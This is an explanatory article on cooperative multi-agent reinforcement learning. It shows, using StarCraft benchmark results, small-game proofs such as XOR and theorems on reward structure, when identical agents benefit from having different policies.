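# Why teams of identical agents can gain from different policies: evidence from StarCraft and other cooperative tasks

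## Identical units, shared networks and the StarCraft benchmark

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to increase a reward shared by the whole team. The agents may be robots, traffic signals or units in a video game. They are often identical, meaning that they have the same abilities, receive observations in the same format and choose from the same actions. Researchers usually train a single neural network and copy it to every agent. This greatly reduces training but makes it harder for the agents to behave differently, which would sometimes help the team.

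A battle in the computer game StarCraft II shows why identical agents can gain from different policies. On a map named corridor, six Zealots, close-combat soldiers with the same health and weapon, face 24 Zerglings. In *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a team on this map and examined how it won. Six Zealots that attack together lose because they are outnumbered. In the learned strategy, one Zealot draws most of the enemies away and dies, while its teammates kill the small group that stayed behind. Another Zealot then draws away some of the remaining enemies. Any of the six could have been the first decoy, but the plan fails if all six leave or all six stay.

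Using a decoy is not the only plan, though. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, who designed the map, expected the Zealots to stand together and block the narrow passage so that the Zerglings could not surround them. Zealots in a wall behave much more alike than a decoy and five fighters do. So even here, behaving differently is one way to win but may not be necessary.

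### The task and two ways of learning it

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step the world is in a state s, and each of n agents receives an observation oᵢ of only part of s. Agent i then picks an action aᵢ. Given the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ), the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, **a**), and the team receives one reward r(s, **a**). The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, discounted by a factor γ below 1 at each time step.

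A policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action, given agent i's history τᵢ of observations and actions. The agents choose at the same time and without consulting each other, so the probability of a joint action is a plain product:

π(**a** | τ₁, …, τₙ) = π₁(a₁ | τ₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | τₙ)

Much of the later argument depends on that product. If two agents must take different actions at the same moment, neither can see the other's choice before making its own.

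Agents are restricted to local information only when they act. During training, which normally happens in a simulator, the algorithm can use any information. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions network parameters, the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of value. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and two families of methods use it.

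Value decomposition starts from the team value Q(s, **a**), the reward the team can expect if it takes the joint action **a** in state s. Ten units with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, too many to compare one by one. The algorithm therefore learns a separate value Qᵢ for each agent's own action and combines these into the team value. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) adds them up. Since a sum is largest when every term is largest, each agent can take the action with its own highest Qᵢ, and no central controller has to compare joint actions. QMIX, the method of *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), replaces the sum with a small network whose weights cannot be negative. The team value then never falls when one agent's value rises, so agents can still choose their actions separately.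 All such methods require the best joint action to consist of each agent's own best action, as Fu, Yu and colleagues state in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Policy gradient methods skip the comparison of values and adjust the policy directly. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better agent i's action turned out than that estimate, and the update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The most common version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far one update can move the policy. For agents that share one set of weights θ, *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

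J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) ]

Here ρᵢ is the new probability of the action that agent i took, divided by the old one, and the clip keeps that ratio close to 1. The sum over i combines every agent's experience to update the same θ. This speeds up learning when the agents need to learn the same behavior, but can hinder it when they need to learn opposite behaviors.

### Three ways to give a team its policies

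The case for sharing weights is mostly practical. The largest allied team in the StarCraft benchmark has 27 Marines. Giving each Marine its own network requires 27 times as many weights, and each network learns from only one Marine's experience, whereas a shared network learns from all 27. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) write that sharing cuts training times to tractable levels, but warn that it can also harm learning.

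Using the same policy for every agent limits what a team can do. Teams in which everyone runs the same policy are a subset of the teams in which each member may run its own, so the best team of separate policies scores at least as well as the best team of copies. *MD-BED* (2026) points this out for automated experimenters that work in parallel. However, training may well fail to find the best separate policies, because each network gets less data.

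A compromise between full sharing and full separation is to share the weights but add an agent ID to the network's input. The ID is usually a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single one, so the third of five Marines gets 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 alongside its observation.

| Arrangement | Policy of agent i | Experience that trains each network | Label in Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shared policy | π_θ(aᵢ \| oᵢ) | All agents' | PG-sh |
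| Shared policy with agent ID | π_θ(aᵢ \| oᵢ, i) | All agents' | PG-ID |
| Separate policies | π_θᵢ(aᵢ \| oᵢ) | One agent's | PG-Ind |

*Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in theory, a single policy can reproduce any set of separate policies if each observation includes the agent's ID. In practice, Fu and colleagues expect separate weights to differentiate the agents more strongly but to be harder to train, because there are more weights and less data for each. A smaller drawback of the ID is that its vector has one entry per agent, so a network trained with five agents does not fit a team of eight.

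In this literature, "parameter sharing" often means sharing weights and also giving the network each agent's ID, even when the ID isn't mentioned. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes the agent's index as part of the technique. Samvelyan and colleagues added a one-hot ID in their StarCraft experiments because the agents shared weights. A result for "shared networks" may therefore not be evidence about sharing weights without an ID.

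### Where differences in behaviour come from

Identical agents can act differently because of what they observe, what they remember, which ID they carry or which weights they run. Different observations are often enough. If every Marine follows the rule "step back when badly hurt", an injured Marine retreats while its healthy neighbour keeps firing, even though both have the same policy. With memory, agents that share a policy can also act differently when their current observations match but their histories differ.

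Agents that share a plain policy can act differently only if their observations or histories differ, or if they happen to draw different actions at random. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that when agents have the same observation and history, the network computes the same thing for each of them, including the hidden features. The agents then have the same action probabilities. They may still draw different actions, but nothing coordinates the draws. This limits what plain sharing can achieve, and the limit can be stated exactly and proved.

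Identical robots that share one network can still take different roles when their observations differ. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) placed two physically identical robots at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one, each in front of the other's goal. Two recesses in the middle let a robot pull aside. The robots told each other their positions and velocities, and the network they shared received no ID for either robot. It learned to solve the task by making one robot give way while the other drove through, depending on how they were positioned and moving relative to each other.

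The shared network took about 300 training iterations to learn this, while separate networks needed 20. It was also fragile. Because the layout was symmetric, the network could not use position to decide which robot should yield, so it relied on velocity, which real robots estimate badly. In the physical test, the pair with the shared network kept swapping roles near the middle and finished only 5 of 10 runs within a minute. The pair with separate networks did as well as in simulation. The shared network's lack of memory probably made things worse, since it had to work out each robot's role again at every step.

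Bettini and colleagues call both this kind of difference and differences that come from an ID "apparent". In their terms, a true difference requires different weights. The distinction helps predict which differences will persist under noise, but it matters less for a team's score, because the reward depends on what the agents do.

The word "homogeneous" causes more confusion, since papers apply it to both agents and policies. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) use it first for agents that share observation and action spaces and play similar roles, then for policies that share a single set of weights. Terry and colleagues apply it only to agents, which are homogeneous if one can reorder them without changing the game. Agents that are identical in this sense can still behave differently. Swapping two of the six Zealots on corridor, including their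 positions, leaves the battle unchanged, yet one of the six still goes off as a decoy. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines differences in policy separately from differences in what agents can observe. Conversely, according to *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), different behaviour under one policy does not establish that the agents are of different types.

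### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Most of the large-scale evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019. It leaves out StarCraft II's building and economy and consists of 14 short battles. Each allied unit is a separate agent, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy.

A unit sees a circle of radius 9 around itself. For each friend or enemy inside the circle, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type. The unit cannot tell a teammate outside the circle from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a range of 6. Because it sees farther than it shoots, it has to learn to approach before it fires.

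At each step the team earns points equal to the damage it deals, plus 10 for every kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that the maximum for a battle is about 20. Every unit receives the same reward, even a decoy that deals no damage, and by default nothing is subtracted for lost allies. The team can therefore sacrifice a unit without a direct penalty, but the shared reward makes it hard for the learning algorithm to work out that the decoy helped.

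Papers report the win rate, counting a battle that runs out of time as a loss. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps, played 32 test battles with exploration switched off, and took the median win rate over several independent training runs. A single battle changes a test's win rate by about three percentage points, so a gap of that size between two methods is little evidence that one is better.

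Map names mostly list the units. On 5m_vs_6m, five Marines fight six. The letter s stands for Stalkers, z for Zealots and h for Hydralisks, and a name without "vs", such as 3s5z, means both sides have the same army. Names like corridor and MMM2 have to be looked up. *SMACv2* (2022), the paper that introduced the benchmark's successor, sorts the maps into symmetric ones, asymmetric ones where the enemy has extra units, and "micro-trick" maps that call for a specific manoeuvre. On 3s_vs_5z, for example, the three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, must kite the Zealots by alternately retreating and shooting so that the Zealots never catch them. Samvelyan and colleagues found that a network needs memory to learn this.

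The seven maps below matter most for the question of identical agents. The grades and win rates come from Samvelyan and colleagues. The "nearest enemy" column shows results for a hand-written rule that has the whole team attack the closest enemy until that enemy dies, then move on to the next one.

| Map | Allied team | Enemy team | Grade in 2019 | "Nearest enemy" rule | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
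| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | Hard | 0% | 87% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Hard | 0% | 70% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | Easy | 12% | 97% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | Super hard | 0% | 3% |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Super hard | 0% | 1% |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | Super hard | 0% | 69% |
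| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | Super hard | 0% | 2% |

The column of zeros could have causes other than uniform behaviour. The rule makes all units do the same thing, but it also never retreats, kites or uses the terrain, and any of those faults could explain the defeats. Uniform behaviour can even help, because concentrated fire removes enemies, and their weapons, sooner than scattered fire does. Concentrated fire becomes wasteful only when it exceeds what is needed to kill the target. If five Marines shoot at an enemy that two could finish, some of them should pick another target. The teams in the QMIX column had agent IDs and still won almost nothing on corridor or 6h_vs_8z, so IDs alone were not enough for the hardest maps. Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that the algorithms did not explore enough to discover the winning tactics.

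Zhong and colleagues describe the agents in SMAC as mostly homogeneous, which is true of the first five maps in the table, where all allied units are of one type. MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z mix unit types. On MMM2, Medivacs heal and cannot attack, while Marines shoot, so the units in a good team must behave differently whether or not identical units would gain from doing so. An agent's ID on such a map also reveals its unit type, because the same position in the ID vector always belongs to the Medivac. If the ID raises the win rate there, the gain may come from distinguishing Medivacs from Marines, one Marine from another, or both, and we cannot tell which from the win rate alone. The one-type maps are a cleaner test. On 5m_vs_6m, for example, the ID can only distinguish one Marine from another.

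## Proofs that one shared policy can fall short

The limit on plain sharing is easiest to prove in very small games. In the games below, the agents act once, simultaneously, and observe nothing, so a policy is just a list of action probabilities.

### The XOR game

Fu and colleagues analyse the XOR game, in which two agents each choose action 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. The game is named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If one agent always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the team earns 1 every time.

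A plain shared policy cannot carry out that plan. Let a be the probability that the network chooses action 0. Both agents run the same network and draw their actions independently, so the chance that they differ is

P(0, then 1) + P(1, then 0) = a(1−a) + (1−a)a = 2a(1−a)

This equals ½ − 2(a − ½)², which is never more than 0.5 and reaches 0.5 only at a = ½. The two agents do best by each tossing a fair coin, and the two coins land differently half the time. A larger network or longer training would not raise this limit.

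With separate policies, the second agent has its own probability b of choosing 0, and the return becomes a(1−b) + b(1−a). Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the full reward of 1. Fu and colleagues prove that policy gradient learning can reach an optimal solution with separate policies. The slope of the return is 1−2b with respect to a and 1−2a with respect to b, so both slopes are zero when a = b = ½. If noise in training then raises a slightly, the slope for b turns negative and the second agent learns to choose 1 more often, which strengthens the first agent's preference for 0. In a shared network, the same noise moves both agents together, and the slope, now 2−4a, pushes them back to ½.

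Giving the shared network each agent's ID also removes the limit, since it can then output 0 for the first ID and 1 for the second. The proof doesn't show whether training will produce that policy.

### Larger teams

Fu and colleagues extend XOR to n agents with n actions each and call it the permutation game. The team earns 1 only if every agent chooses a different action; for example, eight robots facing eight doors must each take a different door.

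Suppose the shared policy chooses action k with probability pₖ. There are n! ways to assign the n actions to the n agents without repeating any. Each assignment uses every action exactly once, so each has the same probability, and the chance of success is

n! × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probabilities add up to 1. If two of them differ, replacing both with their average keeps the sum the same and raises the product. The product is therefore largest when all the probabilities equal 1/n, so the best plain shared policy succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ. This is 0.5 for two agents, 0.094 for four and 0.0024 for eight. In large teams, each additional agent divides the chance of success by about 2.7.

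Zhong and colleagues give another example, with two actions and an even number n of agents. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. With two agents, this is the XOR game. If the shared policy chooses 0 with probability θ, each of the two winning outcomes has probability θ^(n/2) × (1−θ)^(n/2). This is largest at θ = ½, where it equals 1/2ⁿ, so a shared policy earns at most 2/2ⁿ on average. Separate policies can earn 1, so the ratio is 2/2ⁿ, as Zhong and colleagues state.

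Papers cite this example to show that sharing can be exponentially worse. With more than two agents, however, the reward depends on which agent chooses which action, so this is not really a game between identical agents. With four agents, for example, the choices 0, 0, 1, 1 earn the reward and 0, 1, 0, 1 do not, although two agents chose each action in both cases. If every even split earned the reward, the loss from sharing would grow much more slowly, as the table shows.

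| The team earns 1 if | Best shared policy, 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n agents choose different actions out of n | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.0024 |
| One fixed half chooses 0 and the other half 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0078 |
| Any half chooses 0 and the rest 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.273 |

Separate policies earn 1 in every cell. How much a team loses by sharing one policy therefore depends heavily on how precisely the agents must divide the work and on whether it matters which agent does what.

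### Value decomposition has its own difficulty

Value decomposition is another obstacle in XOR, besides policy sharing. Fu and colleagues prove that it cannot reproduce the game's payoffs, because it requires the best joint actions to be exactly those in which every agent takes one of its own best actions.

If agent 1 values action 0 above action 1, it chooses 0 in every best joint action, so the pair (1, 0) must have a value below the best. But that pair earns the full reward. The same reasoning rules out a preference in agent 2. If neither agent has a preference, all four pairs count as best and must have the same value, yet two of them earn nothing. This argument holds whether or not the agents share a network, so separate networks do not solve the problem.

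The simplest method adds up the agents' values. Its best overall fit to the four payoffs is 0.5 for every pair of actions, which gives the agents no reason to prefer either action. Fu and colleagues also tried QMIX and QPLEX, a method that can represent more kinds of team value. No method brought the error to zero when they trained on all four pairs equally.

A team can still act well when some of its values are wrong. In a second test, the agents mostly took the action that currently looked best and occasionally a random one. All three methods then learned a value close to 1 for one of the two winning pairs, which is enough to win XOR, though the values of the other pairs could be badly wrong. These agents had separate values. Two agents that shared one value network and had no ID would rank the actions identically, choose the same one and get no reward. So in XOR, sharing lowers the reward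 more than value decomposition does. Fu and colleagues argue that the wrong values matter more in longer games, such as Bridge, their grid-world version of XOR.

### Autoregressive policies

The agents in XOR have to choose without knowing each other's choice. An autoregressive policy changes this by having them choose in order, with each agent seeing the actions of those before it:

π(a₁, a₂) = π(a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁)

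In XOR, the first agent can toss a coin and the second can choose the opposite. With n agents, each agent's policy depends on all the earlier actions. Policies of this form can produce any joint distribution over actions, so the team can do as well as a central controller that sees the same information. All the agents can even share one network without an ID, because their inputs differ in how many earlier actions they include. Fu and colleagues left the ID out of their autoregressive networks.

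They measure the variety of a team's behaviour by its entropy, which is 0 if the team always plays the same joint action and log m if it plays m joint actions equally often. If each agent in the permutation game chooses at random among the actions not yet taken, the first agent has n options, the next has n−1, and so on. All n! winning assignments are then equally likely, so the entropy is log(n!).

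Agents that choose independently can also win every time, but only if each agent always repeats its own action, which means an entropy of 0. If one agent sometimes chose action x and sometimes action y, its n−1 teammates would have to avoid both. That would leave them n−2 actions, so at least two of them would choose the same one.

With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions win. Over 1,000 test games, the autoregressive policy that Fu and colleagues trained used all 24, while their separate policies used only one.

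Both teams earn the full reward, so the extra entropy is not an advantage in this game, though it could help a team that has to adapt to unfamiliar partners. But each agent has to wait for the earlier agents' actions and receive them over a reliable channel. Fu and colleagues also report slower training, particularly with many agents.

### Updating separate policies at the same time

Giving each agent its own policy avoids the limit on sharing, but the agents' updates can conflict. Zhong and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents earn 2 if they choose different actions, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1.

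Suppose each agent chooses action 0 with probability 0.8, so the team earns 0.6 on average. An agent that assumes its teammate will not change expects 0.4 from action 0 and 1.4 from action 1, so it switches to 1. If both agents switch at once, the team earns −1, the worst possible result. The same thing happens whenever both agents choose 0 with probability above 0.6.

Updating the agents one after the other solves the problem here. Agent 1 switches to action 1. Given that switch, agent 2 compares 2 for action 0 with −1 for action 1 and always chooses action 0, so the team now earns 2.

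In this example, the agents jump to the action that looks best. Smaller steps reduce the danger, as in another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, where two agents each choose a number and the reward is their product. Starting from 1 and −1, a gradient step of size 3 takes them to −2 and 2, and the reward drops from −1 to −4. With a step of size 0.5, they reach 0.5 and −0.5, and the reward rises to −0.25. PPO's limit on each update should make such clashes milder in practice, though it does not rule them out.

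Zhong and colleagues' training method updates the agents one at a time, in a random order each round, and each update accounts for the ones before it. They prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the team's return never falls from one round to the next. The practical version relies on approximations. On two simulated-robot tasks, it took about 8% longer to train than a standard PPO method with a shared network.

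The idealised method converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that no agent can improve on by changing only its own. In a team with one common reward, this equilibrium can still be far from the best outcome. Two agents tossing fair coins in XOR are at a Nash equilibrium because each agent's expected reward is 0.5 whatever it does, as long as the other keeps tossing a coin.

### When a shared optimum is stable

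In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues studied games in which swapping the players does not change the payoffs. They proved that if no small change to the shared policy improves the team's reward, as with fair coins in XOR, then no single agent can improve it by changing its own policy, however large the change.

To see why, suppose one agent could raise the reward by switching to some action. Let all the agents instead shift a tiny probability ε towards that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is proportional to ε², which is far smaller. The gain from one agent switching therefore outweighs any harm from several switching at once, so the small shared change would improve the reward, which contradicts the starting assumption.

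The game with payoffs 2, 0 and −1 fits the rule. If both agents choose action 0 with probability p, the team earns an average of −5p² + 6p − 1, which peaks at 0.8 when p = 0.6. At that probability, each agent expects the same reward from both actions, so neither gains by switching alone.

Suppose an engineer trains a shared policy until it stops improving, then copies the network and continues to train only one agent's copy. If the shared policy has reached a local optimum, the extra training cannot help, and at least two agents' policies have to change for the team to improve.

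Emmons and colleagues then ask whether small changes by several agents, each in its own direction, could improve the reward. Except in games with certain ties in their payoffs, they can if the shared policy uses randomness, but not if every agent always takes the same action. In the paper's version of XOR, two self-driving taxis earn 2 by serving different groups of passengers and 1 by serving the same group. Under the best shared policy, each taxi chooses a group by coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. But if one taxi starts to favour one group, the other can raise the reward by favouring the other group.

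A deterministic shared policy can be stable and still earn less than separate policies could. In another example, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. A shared policy that randomizes between b and c succeeds at most 39% of the time, so the best shared policy is to choose a. Separate policies could earn the extra ε, which is small, but training that starts from everyone choosing a will not get there in small steps, because the reward falls as soon as any robot deviates.

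To find out how common the unstable case is, Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. In games where the highest payoff always went to players who chose the same action, the best shared policy they found was never unstable. Real tasks do not have randomly drawn payoffs, so we cannot use these percentages to estimate how often a StarCraft team would benefit from giving its agents different policies.

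### Teams that lose nothing by sharing

Control theorists have asked when a team can use identical policies without performing worse. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) calls a team "symmetrically optimal" if, for any set of policies, there is a single policy that does at least as well when every member uses it.

If two agents are interchangeable and the team's cost is a convex function of their policies taken together, some shared policy does at least as well as any pair of different ones. Suppose the agents have policies x and y. Swapping the policies leaves the cost unchanged, so by convexity, giving both agents the average of x and y results in a cost no higher than the original. XOR does not satisfy the convexity condition, since averaging "always 0" and "always 1" makes both agents choose by a fair coin flip, which halves the reward.

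*Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) proves that identical policies are optimal for a class of convex teams whose agents do not affect one another's movements. Without convexity, a finite team is guaranteed only an "exchangeable" optimal solution, meaning that relabelling the agents leaves the probabilities of their joint behaviour unchanged. In XOR, for example, a single coin toss could decide which agent always plays 0 and which always plays 1. Each agent is equally likely to get either job, but the two end up with different policies. Showing both agents the same coin would not help a plain shared policy, because both would see the same result and have the same action probabilities. An ID would let the policy give them the different instructions they need.

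Very large teams can often do well with one shared policy if each agent randomizes independently. In an example from *Optimality of Independently Randomized Symmetric Policies for Exchangeable Stochastic Teams* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2020), each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the cost is the squared distance between the average choice and ½. The cost is ¼ if all agents make the same fixed choice, but if n agents each toss a fair coin, the expected cost is 1/(4n), which approaches zero as the team grows. Sanjari and colleagues prove a more general result for teams whose agents affect one another only through averages and whose cost changes smoothly with those averages. The permutation game does not meet these conditions because a single collision eliminates the whole reward, so sharing a policy works worse as the team grows.

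Even a small team can share one policy without losing performance if its members see the situation differently. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, state a theorem to this effect for interchangeable agents that each see the complete state of the world from their own viewpoint. For example, two robots in a room could both follow the policy "whoever is further left takes the left door". They would not need IDs because their positions distinguish them.

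Besides the conditions Chen and colleagues list, the theorem requires that no two agents have the same local state. If both agents in XOR have the same constant state, every listed condition holds, but the best shared policy earns only half the optimum. When all the agents' states differ, each agent can work out the same ordering of the team and find its own place in it.

### Which assumptions hold in StarCraft

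The proof for XOR assumes that the agents have no ID, receive the same observation, draw their actions independently and do not communicate. Some of these assumptions do not hold for StarCraft teams.

Many shared policies receive an agent ID as input, as in Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments, so the proofs about sharing without IDs do not apply to those results. With an ID, the network could represent any assignment of roles, so a poor win rate would have to come from training or some other limit.

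StarCraft units also rarely receive identical observations. When two Marines stand side by side, one sees its teammate to its right and the other sees its teammate to its left. One network with no ID would win XOR every time by following the rule "choose 0 if your teammate is to your right, otherwise choose 1". Differences in health or distance from the enemy could also distinguish the units.

Chen and colleagues go further and list one-type maps, including 6h_vs_8z, as games in which sharing a policy does not hurt performance. But their theorem assumes that every agent sees the complete state, and a StarCraft unit sees only its surroundings. A Marine at one end of a spread-out line may not see the other end, in which case it cannot tell whether it is the unit closest to the enemy. Positions also change during a battle. If the leftmost Marine has a special job, it swaps jobs with any Marine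 that passes to its left, much as the robots in Bettini and colleagues' corridor kept swapping roles.

Agents that share a policy can also come to act differently over time if they have memory. Suppose two agents play XOR repeatedly and remember their last action and reward. They can choose at random until their actions differ, then each repeat its own action. On average they lose one round in total, so they win about 19 of 20 rounds, while agents without memory would win 10. Networks with memory could do the same in a StarCraft battle, which lasts many steps. This is less useful when a mistake is hard to undo. If three Zealots on corridor run off as decoys at the same moment, the team may lose the battle before they can sort out their roles.

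The other two assumptions mostly hold in StarCraft. Agents normally choose at the same time and without exchanging messages, unless researchers add a channel, as autoregressive policies require. Policy gradient agents draw their actions independently. Value-based agents always take the action with the highest value in test battles, so two units with the same observations, the same history and no ID make the same choice every time. In XOR they would earn 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from independent coin tosses.

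Plain sharing should therefore hurt a StarCraft team most when units with nearly identical views must immediately do different things. We cannot tell from the proofs how often that happens in a battle, or how much of the win rate depends on it.

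## Which team rewards favour different behaviour

The XOR game rewards a team only when its two agents act differently, so identical behaviour lowers the team's reward. With most rewards, the effect of identical behaviour is harder to see. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) predict it from the form of the reward, for problems in which identical agents divide their effort among several tasks.

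The quantity they predict is the heterogeneity gain:

ΔR = R_het − R_hom

Here R_het is the highest reward the team can earn when each agent may divide its effort in its own way, and R_hom is the highest when all agents must divide their effort identically. The gain is never negative, and it compares behaviours, regardless of how many networks produce them.

### From effort to reward

Suppose there are N agents and M tasks, and agent i puts effort rᵢⱼ into task j. Efforts cannot be negative, and each agent's efforts add up to at most 1. Effort may be the share of its troops an agent sends to a battlefield, or how close a robot is to a goal. For example, a team is homogeneous if every agent puts 0.75 into task A and 0.25 into task B, and heterogeneous if one agent works only on A and another only on B.

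The reward takes two steps to compute. An inner operator T turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer operator U turns the task scores into the team's reward:

R = U( T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M) )

Swapping two agents or two tasks must not change the result, and neither operator may decrease when one of its inputs increases. The simplest choices are the minimum, the mean and the maximum. An inner max suits a task that one agent can finish alone, such as finding a lost object. An inner min suits a task that needs everyone's help, such as lifting a heavy table, because the least committed agent determines the score. An outer min makes the reward depend on the worst-served task, so the team cannot neglect any of them, whereas under an outer max the team only needs to serve one task well.

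With two agents, two tasks, an inner max and an outer min, each task's score is the highest effort either agent puts into it, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. If both agents split their effort evenly, each task scores 0.5 and the team earns 0.5. No other split shared by both agents does better, because any effort they add to one task comes out of the other. If each agent takes a different task, both tasks score 1 and the team earns 1, a gain of 0.5.

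An inner min removes this gain. Two specialists earn 0, since each task has one agent that contributes nothing to it, while two agents that split their effort still earn 0.5. With an inner mean, both arrangements earn 0.5, so again there is no gain. But if an agent cannot divide its effort, two agents that act alike must choose the same task and leave the other with a score of 0, so specialists earn 0.5 more.

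| Inner operator (outer min) | Both split evenly | Both on one task | One task each | Gain if effort is divisible | Gain if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The curvature theorems

Amir and colleagues go beyond single cases by looking at how each operator responds to inequality. When the same total is spread less evenly, a Schur-convex function never falls and a Schur-concave function never rises. Formally, one list is less even than another with the same total if its largest number is at least as large as the other's, its two largest add up to at least as much, and so on down the list.

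For example, efforts of 1 and 0 are less even than efforts of 0.5 and 0.5. The sum of squares, which is Schur-convex, is 1 for the uneven efforts and 0.5 for the even ones. The sum of square roots, which is Schur-concave, is 1 for the uneven efforts and 1.41 for the even ones. The mean is both because it depends only on the total. A function is strictly Schur-convex if it always rises when the same total is spread less evenly.

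The theorems below assume at least two agents, at least two tasks and divisible effort.

**Theorem 3.1.** Suppose every inner operator is strictly Schur-convex and the outer operator increases whenever any task score increases. Then the gain is positive unless every best homogeneous allocation puts all effort into a single task.

The proof starts from a best homogeneous allocation in which each agent divides its effort among tasks. It keeps the total effort on each task fixed but redistributes that effort among the agents so that as many as possible work on only one task. The agents' efforts on at least one task become less even, which raises that task's score, and no other task's score falls, so the team's reward rises.

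Suppose a task's score is the sum of the agents' squared efforts on it, and the reward is the sum of the square roots of the scores. Two agents that both put c into task 1 and 1−c into task 2 earn √2·c + √2·(1−c), which is about 1.41 for every c. Two specialists, one on each task, earn 2. If the reward is instead the plain sum of the scores, the best homogeneous team puts everything into one task and earns 2, the same as the specialists. This second reward falls under the theorem's exception, where the theorem does not settle whether there is a gain.

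**Theorem 3.2.** If every inner operator is Schur-concave, the gain is zero, whatever the outer operator.

Whatever the original allocation, if every agent switches to the team's average, the total effort on each task stays the same and is spread evenly across agents, so no score falls. The homogeneous team therefore does at least as well as the original.

**Theorem 3.3.** The gain is zero if the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex and the task scores are non-negative, are zero for tasks nobody works on, and always sum to the same constant.

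If every agent works on the same task, that task's score equals the entire constant and the other tasks score zero. The scores are then as uneven as possible, so the team earns the maximum reward with all its agents acting alike.

The constant-sum condition is restrictive. An inner mean meets it, but an inner max does not. With two agents, two tasks and an inner max, the task scores add up to 1 if both agents split evenly between the tasks and to 2 if each takes one task. When the condition fails, specialists can outperform the best homogeneous team even if the outer operator is Schur-convex. Amir and colleagues show this with the softmax operator, an average that weights each number x in proportion to e^(tx). At t = 0 it is the plain mean, and it approaches the max as t grows and the min as t becomes very negative. With two agents, two tasks, t = 2 for the inner operator and t = 1 for the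 outer one, specialists earn 0.88 and the best homogeneous team earns 0.73. Both operators favour inequality, the inner one more strongly.

Theorem 3.1 does not cover the example with an inner max and an outer min, because raising the better of two scores does not raise their minimum. Amir and colleagues therefore worked out each of the nine combinations of min, mean and max separately. The table gives the gains for teams with at least as many agents as tasks.

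| Outer operator | Inner operator | Gain if effort is divisible | Gain if each agent must choose one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| min | max | (M−1)/M | 1 |
| mean | max | (M−1)/M | (M−1)/M |
| min | mean | 0 | N/M rounded down, divided by N |
| The other six combinations | | 0 | 0 |

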